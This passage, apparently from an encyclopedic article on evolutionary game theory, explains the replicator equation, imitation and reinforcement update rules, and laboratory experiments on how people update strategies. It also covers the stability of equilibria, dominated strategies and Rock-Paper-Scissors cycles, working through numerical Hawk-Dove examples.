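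Maynard Smith continued to cite Parker's flies in support of the theory, writing in 1989 that they behaved in "precisely the way predicted". He was referring to Parker's earlier doctoral work on how long a male waits at a dropping for females before moving to a fresher one. Many males compete this way by persistence, without fighting, and Maynard Smith conceded in Web of Stories' *Geoffrey Parker's dung flies* that this "wasn't quite" his war of attrition.

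Evidence from other animals favours Parker and Thompson's explanation of fights. In the same 1989 article, Maynard Smith described funnel-web spiders, which compete for webs. Early in a fight they vibrate the web, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter spider retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser can make it win.

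## Repeated play and adjustment by payoff

The animals in Maynard Smith's models inherit their strategies, whereas people change strategy many times in a life, often after seeing how a choice turned out for them or for someone else. When economists took up evolutionary game theory, around 1990, they needed payoffs to change behaviour without births or deaths. In their models, people play much the same game many times and drift towards strategies with higher payoffs.

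### Recurrent play and repeated games

"Repeated play" can mean two things. In recurrent play, members of a large population play the same game again and again, each time with a different opponent, like drivers who meet at a narrow bridge. In a repeated game, the same partners meet every time and can react to what happened before, like two farmers who share a well. A farmer who takes less water today may find more in the well tomorrow, but a driver who gives way gets nothing for it later because the other driver has gone.

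A player in a repeated game therefore has to consider how each move will affect the partner's later moves, as in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas a player in recurrent play meets a new opponent each time and carries over only experience. Payoff-driven adjustment, in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common, is mainly a theory of recurrent play.

John Nash described adjustment by payoff before evolutionary game theory existed. His 1950 doctoral thesis gives two interpretations of his equilibrium, one for rational players who work out the solution and one that he called "mass action". In the second, each position in the game has a large population of participants, and one is drawn at random from each population whenever the game is played. Nash wrote that these participants only have to gather experience of how well their available strategies pay, without knowing the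 structure of the game or doing any complex reasoning.

Once the share of people using each strategy has settled down, anyone who plays often enough learns roughly what each strategy earns on average against the opponents they meet. If people keep only the strategies that earn the most, nobody can gain by switching, and the shares form a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, if nine hunters in ten go for the stag, a hunter who has tried both will have averaged about 3.6 from stag and 3 from hare. That hunter can prefer the stag without any beliefs about what other hunters think. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem, by contrast, requires each player to know that the other is rational and what the other expects.

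Nash's argument, however, assumes that the shares have already settled and does not explain how they got there. The economist Jörgen Weibull later studied the same set-up formally. His players are drawn at random from large populations, one population for each position. They respond to the observed advantage of each strategy by imitating others or trying something new, in some versions with the help of memory. He established connections between the long-run behaviour of these populations and Nash equilibrium, which required a precise description of how the shares change.

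### The replicator equation from inheritance

The standard description of adjustment by payoff came from biology. In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, Taylor and Jonker (1978) noted that people had made many claims about what happens to a population away from an evolutionarily stable strategy, but nobody had systematically worked out how it changes over time. They assumed that each individual uses one strategy all its life and that its offspring use the same one.

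Let n_i be the number of individuals using strategy i, and N the size of the whole population, so that the strategy's share is x_i = n_i/N. Suppose that each user of strategy i adds offspring at a rate equal to its payoff, π_i. Then n_i grows at the rate π_i, and N grows at the rate π̄, the average payoff in the population. A ratio grows at the rate of its top minus the rate of its bottom, so the share x_i grows at the rate π_i − π̄. Written as an equation:

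dx_i/dt = x_i (π_i − π̄)

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less, even if its users are still increasing in number.

The Hawk–Dove game with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10 shows how it works. If 10 per cent of the population are Hawks, a Hawk averages 3.3 and a Dove 1.8, and the population average is 0.1 × 3.3 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.95. The Hawks' share therefore grows at the rate 3.3 − 1.95 = 1.35. Since the share is 0.1, it is rising by 0.135 per unit of time, or 1.35 percentage points in a tenth of a unit. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

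| Share of Hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Average payoff | Change in Hawks' share per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.95 | +0.135 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.80 | +0.160 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.55 | +0.105 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.240 |

Starting from 10 per cent Hawks, the population takes about 0.65 units of time to reach 20 per cent, 1.4 to reach 30 per cent and 3.4 to reach 39 per cent. The share of Hawks approaches 40 per cent without ever reaching it, and the average payoff falls from 1.95 towards 1.2.

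Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't affect how the strategies' shares change, because the average payoff rises by that amount too. Doubling every payoff only doubles the speed of change. A strategy that nobody uses stays at zero even if it would have paid well, since the equation multiplies its advantage by its share.

Taylor and Jonker chose exponential growth as the simplest hypothesis and stressed that there were undoubtedly many others. The philosopher Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange*, traces how their equation still became the default. Zeeman developed it in 1980, and Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it in 1983. Attempts to broaden the study to every process in which better strategies grow faster have not displaced it.

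### The replicator equation from imitation

Taylor and Jonker also mentioned a second mechanism, in which individuals switch to strategies that are doing well. They did not develop it, but it leads to the same equation if individuals switch in one particular way.

Suppose that in every round each player looks at one other member of the population, chosen at random. If the other earned more, the player copies the other's strategy with probability β times the difference in payoff, where β is small enough to keep this below 1. Otherwise the player changes nothing. Suppose again that 10 per cent of the population are Hawks and, for the moment, that everyone earns exactly the average for their strategy. Doves who look at a Hawk make up 9 per cent of the population (0.9 × 0.1), and each switches with probability 1.5β. Another 9 per cent are Hawks who look at a Dove, and they don't switch. The share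 of Hawks therefore rises by 0.09 × 1.5β = 0.135β, which is β times the first entry in the last column of the table.

With more than two strategies, strategy i gains players from every strategy that earns less and loses players to every strategy that earns more. The net flow to i from each other strategy j is β x_i x_j (π_i − π_j). These flows sum to β x_i (π_i − π̄), which is again the replicator equation, with a different speed. The players all have the same number of offspring, and none of them calculates a best strategy.

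Traulsen and Hauert (2009) present the two derivations together in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. They also point out that the resulting equation depends on the form of the switching rule. If people switch to any strategy with a higher payoff with the same probability, however small the gain, the result is a different equation, sometimes called "imitate the better".

### Why copy in proportion?

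The economist Schlag argued in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996; final version 1998) that a sensible person with a very short memory would choose proportional switching. That would give theorists a reason to assume the rule besides getting the right answer.

In Schlag's model, people choose repeatedly from a fixed set of actions with uncertain payoffs that lie between a known minimum and maximum. After each round, a person sees what one other person did and earned, and forgets everything from earlier rounds. The sampling is symmetric, meaning A is as likely to see B as B is to see A. Each person wants what Schlag calls an "improving" rule, one that never lowers the expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the payoffs and however many people use each action.

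Under an improving rule, a person can only keep their current action or imitate the one they observed. Any other action might be the worst of all, and the person has no information that could rule this out. Suppose also that one person earned x and sees somebody earn y from a different action, while a second person is in the reverse position, having earned y and seen x. The first person's probability of switching minus the second's must be proportional to y − x.

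The rule "copy anyone who did better" fails this test. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 10, and a safe action always yields 3 while a risky one yields 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4. When a user of the safe action and a user of the risky one compare payoffs, the safe user has done better 60 per cent of the time. More people therefore switch to the safe action than away from it, and in a large population everyone ends up with the worse choice, because the rule takes into account how often an action does better but not by how much.

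Now suppose people switch with a probability of one-tenth of the payoff gap. A safe user who sees a risky user get 10 switches with probability 0.7. This happens 40 per cent of the time, so the overall probability is 0.28. A risky user who gets 0 and sees a safe user get 3 switches with probability 0.3. This happens 60 per cent of the time, so the overall probability is 0.18. The difference, 0.10, is one-tenth of the gap between the average payoffs, 4 for the risky action and 3 for the safe one. The net flow between the actions therefore follows the average payoffs, even though people see only single results.

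Among improving rules, the one with the largest possible β improves payoffs fastest. That β is 1 divided by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. In the Hawk–Dove game a Hawk can win 4 or lose 10, so the largest β is 1/14. If Hawks start at 10 per cent, their share then rises by about one percentage point in the first round and reaches 30 per cent after about twenty rounds.

Several rules tie for the fastest. Under one of them, a person considers only their own payoff and copies whoever they happen to see, with a probability that rises the further their payoff falls short of the maximum. In the example, a safe user would switch with probability 0.7, and a risky user would switch only after getting 0, which happens 60 per cent of the time. The difference between the switching probabilities is again 0.10, but there is far more switching in both directions. Schlag prefers proportional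 imitation because it never copies someone who did worse, involves the least switching, and makes the population's average payoff vary the least. But because the rules tie, people who ignore what others earn can produce the same movement in the population as people who compare payoffs carefully.

Schlag's argument depends heavily on people forgetting earlier rounds. Anyone able to keep a running average of a few dozen rounds could often do better than by copying based on one observation. Schlag's person also judges each round as if newly arrived, without considering how the population will change. This matters in a game because the guarantee covers only current payoffs. When 10 per cent of the population are Hawks, each Dove who turns Hawk gains, but the population's average payoff falls.

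In a follow-up, *Which one should I imitate?* (1996), Schlag let people see two others before choosing. The best rule is then a variant of proportional imitation, and the population follows a process from a broader family, in which mixtures of strategies with higher payoffs also grow faster. In another follow-up, Björnerstedt and Schlag let the rules themselves compete, with those that earned more becoming more common. Selection favoured the improving rules that make payoffs rise, but only in the weak sense that no rival could drive them out.

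Schlag proved that when everyone in a large population uses the best rule, the actual shares playing each strategy stay close to a round-by-round version of the replicator equation for any fixed number of rounds. The match is closer in larger populations. The proof does not extend to the indefinite future, because over unlimited time chance events can move a finite population away from the equation's path.

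### Other update rules

An update rule is the exact procedure a player uses to decide whether to change strategy. Imitation in proportion to payoff is one of many such rules, which differ most in what a player has to know.

| Update rule | What the player does | What the player must know |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Copies a better-paid player with a probability proportional to the gap | Own payoff, and one other player's strategy and payoff |
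| Imitate the best | Copies the best-paid player in view | The strategies and payoffs of everyone in view |
| Reinforcement | Repeats whatever has paid well | Own past choices and payoffs |
| Best response to recent play | Chooses what pays most against the opponents' recent choices | The payoffs of the game, and the opponents' choices |
| Logit response | Does the same but makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake | The same |

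Reinforcement requires the least knowledge, since a player can use it without knowing that other people are involved. In a 1995 model by Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its weight, then adds the payoff received to that weight. If two actions each start with a weight of 10 and the first yields a payoff of 4, the weights become 14 and 10, and the chance of choosing the first action rises from 50 to 58 per cent. As the total weight grows, each new payoff changes these chances less, so learning is fast at first and then slows down.

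Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997 that a close relative of this rule leads to the replicator equation. The related rule uses payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. After each round, the probability of the action just taken moves towards 1 by a fraction of the remaining gap equal to the payoff, so a payoff of 0.3 closes three-tenths of the gap.

A player plays Hawk a tenth of the time against a population with 10 per cent Hawks. On the new scale, Hawk's average payoff is 0.95 and Dove's is 0.843. Choosing Hawk raises the probability of Hawk by 0.95 × 0.9 on average, and choosing Dove lowers it by 0.843 × 0.1. Since the player chooses Hawk one time in ten and Dove nine times in ten, the expected change is 0.0855 − 0.0759, just under one percentage point, as with proportional imitation. But a player who wins the prize of 4 as Hawk even once receives the maximum payoff and will play Hawk for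 ever after. Börgers and Sarin therefore obtained the replicator equation as a limit, with very small steps taken very often.

Best response to recent play requires more of the player. In the Hawk–Dove game, the player should choose Hawk if fewer than 40 per cent of recent opponents were Hawks and Dove if more were. To work this out, the player must know the payoffs and have noticed what opponents did, though not what they earned. If everyone revised at once in a population with 10 per cent Hawks, all would become Hawks, then all would become Doves, and so on. Models usually avoid this by letting only a few players revise at any moment. Best response is also innovative, in Traulsen and Hauert's term, because a player may pick a strategy that nobody is currently using, whereas imitators cannot bring back a strategy they have all abandoned.

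People make mistakes, but presumably fewer when a mistake would lower their payoff more. Logit response models this by giving each action a probability proportional to e^(π/η), where π is its expected payoff and η measures the noise. When 10 per cent of the population are Hawks, Hawk's expected payoff is 1.5 higher than Dove's. A player then chooses Hawk 95 per cent of the time if η = 0.5, 82 per cent if η = 1 and 54 per cent if η = 10. As η approaches 0, the rule becomes best response. Traulsen and Hauert describe an imitation rule with the same S-shaped curve, in which a player compares their payoff with one other person's and sometimes copies a worse strategy.

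Some rules need less information than any of these except reinforcement. Under one such rule, a player keeps a strategy as long as its payoff exceeds some target and otherwise tries another. *Best experienced payoff* rules, in which a player tries each strategy and keeps the one that did best, belong with the heuristics. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (2021) argues that experimenters could tell whether people use rules based on self-evaluation or on imitation by controlling what participants see, because the two kinds of rule need different information.

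### What a payoff means when people imitate

Maynard Smith measured animals' payoffs by reproductive success, and he called this the main justification for applying game theory to them. Even if two stags want different things, their payoffs can be compared by counting offspring, and the stag with more offspring passes on more copies of its strategy. This justification doesn't apply when strategies spread by imitation instead of inheritance.

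Classical utility represents one person's preferences on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, so it gives no basis for comparing payoffs between people. Suppose Anna gets 3 and Ben gets 4 from a different strategy, and Anna copies him with a probability proportional to the difference of 1. Halving all of Ben's utilities changes neither his preferences nor the choices classical theory predicts for him, but he now gets 2, and Anna has no reason to copy him. Her behaviour then depends on an arbitrary choice about Ben's scale. To avoid this, the modeller must assume that one person's payoff can be meaningfully larger than another's.

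Grüne-Yanoff turns this into a dilemma for social scientists in *Evolutionary game theory, interpersonal comparisons and natural selection* (2011). The biological reading applies little to human society, because strategies there rarely spread through the reproduction of the people who use them. Other ways of spreading imply that payoffs can be compared between people, and it is often unclear what such a comparison means. Reinterpreting both how strategies replicate and what selects them avoids the comparison, but the model then no longer describes natural selection. His history of the field adds that Maynard Smith, who was careless about classical theory, wrongly took its utilities to be full measurements of quantity, which made the problem easy to overlook from the start.

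One reply is to let payoffs stand for something observable, such as money, yield or points in a game. Anna can see that Ben harvested four sacks to her three. This works well for choosing between crops, but badly when people value the same visible result differently. A hunter who enjoys hunting may have good reason not to copy a trapper who earns more. The payoff is also no longer utility, which was supposed to include everything a player cares about.

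Alternatively, a payoff could measure whatever makes a strategy likely to be copied. Potochnik argues in *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games* that the usual story exaggerates the break between human behaviour and evolved traits. On this approach, payoffs may represent either biological fitness or the cultural fitness of strategies, and the two can follow different dynamics. The model then doesn't need to compare people's satisfaction, but it risks circularity. If a strategy's payoff is just its tendency to spread, then strategies with higher payoffs spread by definition, and the model explains something only if there is an independent way to determine the payoffs.

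Reinforcement and best response avoid the problem more directly, because each player compares only their own payoffs. Börgers and Sarin derive the replicator equation without any player observing another. In their model, though, the equation describes how one person's habits strengthen or weaken, which is rather different from selection among the members of a population. Schlag's rule in which people attend only to their own payoff is an intermediate case. Nobody compares their payoff with another person's, but the modeller still assumes that a payoff of 3 makes everyone equally ready to switch.

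A bolder reply is that people's utilities are comparable because all humans belong to one species and evolution has given them similar minds. *Intraspecific Economics* (2025) rejects this argument as it stands, because cultural learning played a crucial part in the evolution of human thinking. Common descent therefore does not guarantee that people in different cultures have similar psychologies. The paper looks for a better version of the argument in theories of how genes, culture and technology evolved together.

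The difficulty is serious for a claim that a moral custom spread because its followers were happier. It matters much less in the laboratory, where experimenters pay in money and can show everyone's earnings on a screen, so they can test whether people copy those who earn more.

### How people update in the laboratory

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, set out to measure update rules directly. They divided 400 first-semester biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn into groups of 16. Each group occupied a 4 × 4 grid whose opposite edges were joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, every student chose to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all four neighbours at once. For each pair of neighbours, mutual cooperation paid 30 cents and mutual defection 10. If only one defected, the defector got 40 cents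 and the cooperator nothing. Students in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while those in the other ten got new positions every round.

In the fixed groups the students made 5,760 decisions to stay or switch. At the beginning, 62 per cent of decisions matched the rule "imitate the best", meaning that the student used the strategy of whoever had earned most, themselves included. The share that did not match fell by about 4 per cent of its value each round. Students were also more likely to switch the wider the gap between their own payoff and that of the best-paid neighbour using the other strategy. Defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators.

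This supports imitation less than it seems to, because with only two strategies, a student who tossed a coin would have agreed with the rule half the time. Traulsen and colleagues allowed for this in their own model, where a player either copies the best neighbour or chooses at random. They estimated that 76 per cent of the first choices were random and 24 per cent were imitation, and that the random share had dropped to about 31 per cent by the end. The later estimate may still overstate imitation, because cooperation had declined by then, and a defector surrounded by defectors counts as an imitator just for continuing to defect.

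The clearest evidence that students did more than imitate came from those whose four neighbours had all made the same choice as they had. They had nobody different to copy, yet cooperators switched 28 per cent of the time and defectors 25 per cent. The first figure comes from only 45 decisions, the second from 1,400. Biologists would call such changes mutations, and theorists usually assume that they are rare. Some of these students were probably calculating rather than choosing at random. A cooperator among cooperators may defect to collect the highest payoff before a neighbour does, but this move counts as noise in the model.

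*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010) had the same problem on a 13 × 13 grid. More than 70 per cent of actions were consistent with imitating the best, but according to the paper, chance can look like imitation when there are only two actions. A simulation with the same payoffs provided a sharper test. When everyone in it imitated the best, cooperation ended at either zero or close to 100 per cent, depending on the start. Cooperation in the experiment never settled at either extreme. The paper concludes that the participants did not follow the rule, or remembered more than the last round, or both.

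A much larger experiment cast doubt on whether people look at payoffs at all. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues had 1,229 people in schools across the Spanish region of Aragón play at the same time. They placed 625 on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on an irregular network where people had from 2 to 16 neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and anyone facing a defector got nothing. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had done and earned, with the earnings adjusted for each neighbour's number of neighbours.

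Cooperation began at around 60 per cent, fell quickly to 40 and then slowly to 30, with almost no difference between the two networks. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that a player's own last move and the number of neighbours who had cooperated predicted the player's next move, while the largest payoff difference in view did not. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too. People who had just defected responded weakly to their neighbours and, if anything, cooperated less when their neighbours cooperated more. Earlier work had named this pattern "moody conditional cooperation". Some people instead cooperated or defected most of the time, whatever happened around them.

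The result agreed with *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), which predicted that the shape of the network should make no difference to cooperation if people react to their neighbours' actions and ignore relative payoffs. Models with imitation had predicted that irregular networks would help cooperation considerably.

These experiments do not isolate recurrent play. People who keep the same neighbours for 50 rounds are in a repeated game, where it makes sense to cooperate with neighbours who cooperate, whatever anyone has earned. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also ran a second phase with new neighbours every round. Cooperation was low from the start of that phase, and a sizeable group moved further towards defection, perhaps because they could no longer punish anyone by withdrawing cooperation. However, in *Consistent Strategy Updating in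 Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the decisions of the 400 German students and found consistent updating whether or not the neighbours changed.

Play on a grid also differs from Schlag's theory, in which people learn from others in the same position as themselves. On a grid, a player's neighbours are also their opponents. A defecting neighbour may have earned a lot partly because the player has just cooperated, so copying that neighbour is close to retaliation. José Apesteguia and colleagues had already found, in an experiment with a simple market game, that it matters whom people can observe. Participants imitated when they could see how their competitors were doing, and more strongly when the gap in earnings was larger.

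Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, reported this and then tested for imitation by hiding the earnings information it depends on from some players. They had 144 people, mostly Brussels students, play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 grids with fixed neighbours. Eighty saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and the other 64 saw only the choices. The options were called blue and yellow to avoid suggestive words. If payoffs played no part in people's decisions, the two groups should have behaved alike.

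On the surface, people behaved alike whether or not they could see earnings. Cooperation started at 50 per cent in both conditions and fell to about 30 within ten rounds, and total earnings were similar. In a closer analysis, however, people who could see earnings had about 28 per cent lower odds of cooperating. The more a neighbour had out-earned them, the stronger the effect on whether they switched, as in the market game. The statistics treat each decision as a separate observation, but 144 people in nine groups made all of them, and decisions within a group depend on one another. The evidence is therefore weaker than the number of decisions suggests. An earlier experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel had found no difference between people who saw each neighbour's payoff and people who saw only the average for each strategy, perhaps because both groups had some information about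 payoffs.

People can also respond to payoffs without imitating anyone. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Heinrich Nax and Stuart West tested this in 2015 using public goods games, in which each contribution benefits the whole group but returns less to the contributor than they gave. They varied how much information players had and compared how well several rules explained the contributions. The rule that people learn to increase their own income explained them best. Conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of contributing became clearer, which suggests that part of it had been confusion. Something similar may have happened on the Spanish networks, where Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attributed the slow later decline in cooperation to learning.

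## Where adjustment leads and when it matches rational play

People who adjust by payoff need no theory about their opponents, yet they often end up where perfect reasoners would. Under the replicator equation, a population that settles down does so at a Nash equilibrium, and strategies that do worse than some alternative against every opponent disappear. But some populations never settle, and under other reasonable update rules they can keep using such strategies forever.

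### Rest points and Nash equilibria

A rest point of the replicator equation is a mix of strategies whose shares do not change. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, because the strategies in use all earn the same payoff, but some rest points are not equilibria. In the Hawk–Dove game, a population of Doves stays as it is because there are no Hawks to multiply, although a Hawk would earn more than the Doves do.

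A rest point is stable if a population that starts near it stays near it, and attracting if such a population also returns to it. If a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, some strategy earns more than the average there and, because payoffs change smoothly with the mix of strategies, at every mix close by. Once a few people use this strategy, its share grows until the population has moved some distance away, so the rest point is not stable.

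According to Mailath, the first major message of evolutionary game theory is that an attracting state is a Nash equilibrium. The argument hardly depends on the replicator equation, because it works whenever people on average switch from worse strategies to better ones, provided that somebody uses the better strategy. Mailath imagines a community of traders who all bargain cautiously. If nobody thinks of bargaining boldly, they can go on bargaining cautiously no matter how much more they would earn by being bold.

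Not every equilibrium is stable. Perfectly rational players might play the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, but under payoff-driven adjustment it is only a tipping point, and any small deviation from it leads to all stag or all hare.

### Why an evolutionarily stable strategy attracts

Maynard Smith and Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy without describing how a population moves, so a disturbed population might fail to return to one. Taylor and Jonker, and later Zeeman, showed that it does return under the replicator equation.

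Let p be the stable strategy, which uses action i with probability p_i, and let x be the population's current mix, which is near p. A mix near p is equivalent to a population of p-users with a few mutants, so by the definition of stability p earns more against it than the mutants do. The population's average payoff lies between what the p-users and the mutants earn, so p also earns more than the average: u(p, x) > u(x, x).

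Now multiply the current shares together, raising each to the power that p gives it:

H = x_1^(p_1) × x_2^(p_2) × …

The product H is largest when x equals p. Its growth rate is the sum of the shares' growth rates, each weighted by p_i. Since x_i grows at the rate π_i − π̄ under the replicator equation, this sum equals u(p, x) − u(x, x), which is positive by the first step. Near p, H therefore keeps rising and can stop only at p.

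In the Hawk–Dove game p is 40 per cent Hawk, so H = x^0.4 × (1 − x)^0.6, where x is the share of Hawks. H grows at the rate 5(0.4 − x)². With 10 per cent Hawks, H is 0.374 and growing at a rate of 0.45. H rises more and more slowly towards its maximum of 0.510 as the share of Hawks nears 40 per cent.

Mailath notes that some attracting states of the replicator equation are not evolutionarily stable, so the definition of evolutionary stability identifies only some of the states where a population can settle.

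### One population or two

Where a population ends up also depends on whether its members can tell their roles apart. In Mailath's example, two traders have gains of 4 to divide. Two cautious traders take 2 each, a bold trader takes 3 and leaves 1 for a cautious one, and two bold traders fail to agree and get nothing. If all the traders belong to one population, the only attracting state is half bold and half cautious.

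Suppose that every bargain takes place in one trader's shop, so that people can behave differently as owners and as visitors. Owners do better by being bold when fewer than half of visitors are bold, and visitors do better by being cautious when more than half of owners are bold. If 51 per cent of owners and 49 per cent of visitors are bold, both shares move away from half until all owners are bold and all visitors are cautious. If the percentages are reversed, all owners become cautious and all visitors bold. Half and half is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is no longer stable.

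Reinhard Selten proved a general version of this in 1980. When players know their roles, only a strict equilibrium, in which anyone who changes strategy loses by it, can be evolutionarily stable. A mutant that makes a different but equally good choice when it is the owner never bargains with another owner. Mutants therefore do no worse when they meet each other, which violates the second condition for stability. Many games, including most that have several stages, have no strict equilibrium and so no evolutionarily stable strategy.

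Ryan Oprea, Keith Henwood and Daniel Friedman tested the difference in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (2011). People played a Hawk–Dove game in continuous time, earning money throughout each 120-second period. When everyone belonged to a single population, play came close to the mixed equilibrium. When the experimenters split the same people into two populations that played against each other, play moved clearly towards an equilibrium in which one population plays Hawk and the other Dove. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria of the same payoff table, so classical theory alone would not have predicted the change.

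### Strategies that always do worse

Perfectly rational players never use a dominated strategy, and a population that follows the replicator equation also stops using such strategies in the long run. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators and defectors each grow at the rate of their own payoff minus the population average. The average cancels out in the ratio of cooperators to defectors, so the ratio changes at a proportional rate equal to the cooperators' payoff minus the defectors'. Since defectors always earn between 1 and 2 more, the ratio falls at a rate between 1 and 2. A population that starts with 99 per cent cooperators has only 1 per cent left after about 6.6 units of time.

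Once a strategy has nearly died out, any strategy that did well only against it does worse than some other strategy against all those that remain, so it dies out too. Adjustment thus repeatedly removes dominated strategies, as classical players do by reasoning, but members of the population need not know whether anyone is rational.

A strategy can also be worse than a mixture of others without being worse than any one of them. *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) gives a sufficient, and close to necessary, condition for selection to remove such strategies. The condition is that whenever a mixture would earn more than some strategy, the strategies in the mixture grow faster on average than that strategy. The replicator equation meets this condition.

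The result does not extend to weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative but sometimes do equally well. Mailath gives an example with two populations. Members of the first choose A, which always yields 1, or B, which yields 1 against L and 0 against R. Members of the second choose L or R, and L always yields them 1 more than R. R therefore dies out, and as it does, B's disadvantage shrinks to nothing. If both populations start evenly divided, the share of B falls from a half to a third and stays there, even though a careful reasoner has no reason to choose B.

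### Rock-Paper-Scissors

The equilibrium results apply to populations that settle, but Rock-Paper-Scissors shows that some do not. Suppose a tie is worth 0, a win is worth a and a loss is worth −b. For any positive a and b, the only Nash equilibrium is for each player to choose each action a third of the time. Under the replicator equation, however, the outcome depends on which of a and b is larger.

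| A win pays | A loss costs | What the population does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Spirals in to a third each |
| 1 | 1 | Cycles for ever around a third each |
| 1 | 2 | Spirals outwards, away from a third each |

The product of the three shares shows why. It is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal, and approaches zero as any action becomes rare. Its growth rate is the sum of the three payoffs minus three times the average payoff. The three payoffs add up to a − b, because every opponent gives one action a win, one a loss and one a tie. The average payoff is (a − b)S, where S is the sum of the pairwise products of the shares, because every meeting between different actions produces one win and one loss. The product therefore grows at the rate (a − b)(1 − 3S), and 1 − 3S is positive unless the shares are equal.

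Suppose that half the population plays Rock, 30 per cent Paper and 20 per cent Scissors. The product of the three shares is then 0.03 and S is 0.31, so 1 − 3S is 0.07. If a win pays 2 and a loss costs 1, the product grows at 7 per cent per unit of time and the population moves inwards. If a win pays 1 and a loss costs 2, the product shrinks at the same rate. If a win pays as much as a loss costs, the product stays at 0.03 and the population goes round a closed loop.

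In all three games the population moves from Rock towards Paper, then Scissors, then Rock again, because each action beats the one before. When a win pays 2 and a loss costs 1, a circuit near the centre takes about 7.3 units of time and cuts the distance from equilibrium by about 70 per cent. When a win pays 1 and a loss costs 2, a circuit near the centre takes the same time but more than triples the distance. In that game the population later comes close to all Rock, all Paper and all Scissors in turn, and stays longer at each with every circuit. In the game with equal stakes, each action's share still averages a third over a full cycle, even though the three shares may never all be equal.

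The economists Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins looked for such cycles in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock–Paper–Scissors Population Game* (2014). Participants played in groups of eight, each continuously earning a payoff against the whole group, while a coloured map on the screen showed which choices currently paid well. When players could change their mix of choices only gradually, the groups went through distinct cycles, whose size, speed and direction agreed with standard models of learning. When players could change at once, the cycles were faster and more erratic. In control sessions with separate rounds, like those in earlier experiments, cycles were weak or absent.

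The clearest cycles therefore came from a design that slowed people down and showed them which choice had the highest payoff at that moment. Such conditions may be uncommon outside the laboratory. The experiment also shows how easily cycles can go unnoticed, because average play was fairly close to Nash equilibrium. An economist who had only the averages might have concluded that people were playing the equilibrium.

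### How a bad strategy survives

Cycles can also let dominated strategies survive, because the payoffs never stop changing. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, start with a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff more than a win raises it. They add a fourth action, a twin of Scissors with the same payoffs, and then lower the twin's payoff slightly against every action, so that Scissors strictly dominates it.

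Under the replicator equation, the twin would die out because it earns slightly less than Scissors. Hofbauer and Sandholm consider other rules, including one in which a player picks one of all the actions at random, with equal probability, and switches to it with a probability proportional to the gain. Suppose 20 per cent of the population plays Scissors and 2 per cent plays the twin when both do well. Players are equally likely to consider either, so about as many switch to one as to the other. If each gains 2 percentage points, Scissors grows by a tenth while the twin doubles. When both do badly, each loses about the same fraction of its players. If their payoffs were equal, their shares would become equal. If the twin earns only slightly less, its share is a little smaller, but it survives.

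Hofbauer and Sandholm calculated how much less than Scissors the twin can earn and still survive when a win is worth 1 and a loss −2. Under this rule, in which players compare an action's payoff with their own, the twin's share keeps returning to at least 10 per cent if the twin earns up to 0.31 less than Scissors, and to at least 1 per cent if it earns up to 0.66 less. If players instead compare an action's payoff with the population's average, the limits are 0.14 and 0.22.

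They also proved a more general theorem. In some games, dominated strategies survive from most starting points under every rule that meets four conditions:

- Small changes in payoffs or behaviour cause only small changes in how the population moves.
- Strategies that pay better tend to grow faster.
- The population comes to rest only at Nash equilibria.
- If the best strategy is one that nobody uses, some people start to use it.

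The imitation that produces the replicator equation fails the last two conditions, since nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses. But the dominated twin survived when Hofbauer and Sandholm mixed nine parts of the replicator equation with only one part of the rule that picks from the full list, in a game where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1.1. Always choosing the best response also removes dominated strategies, but this rule fails the first condition, because a tiny change in payoffs can redirect everybody who is revising. When Hofbauer and Sandholm replaced it with the logit rule, under which players make mistakes, the twin could again keep a substantial share.

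*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) showed that even pure imitators can keep playing dominated strategies, depending on how they choose whom to imitate. Earlier, it had seemed that they would always abandon them. In the standard model, a player looks at one random person, so the chance of considering a strategy equals its share of the population. Players who sometimes look at several people may consider rare strategies more or less often than that.

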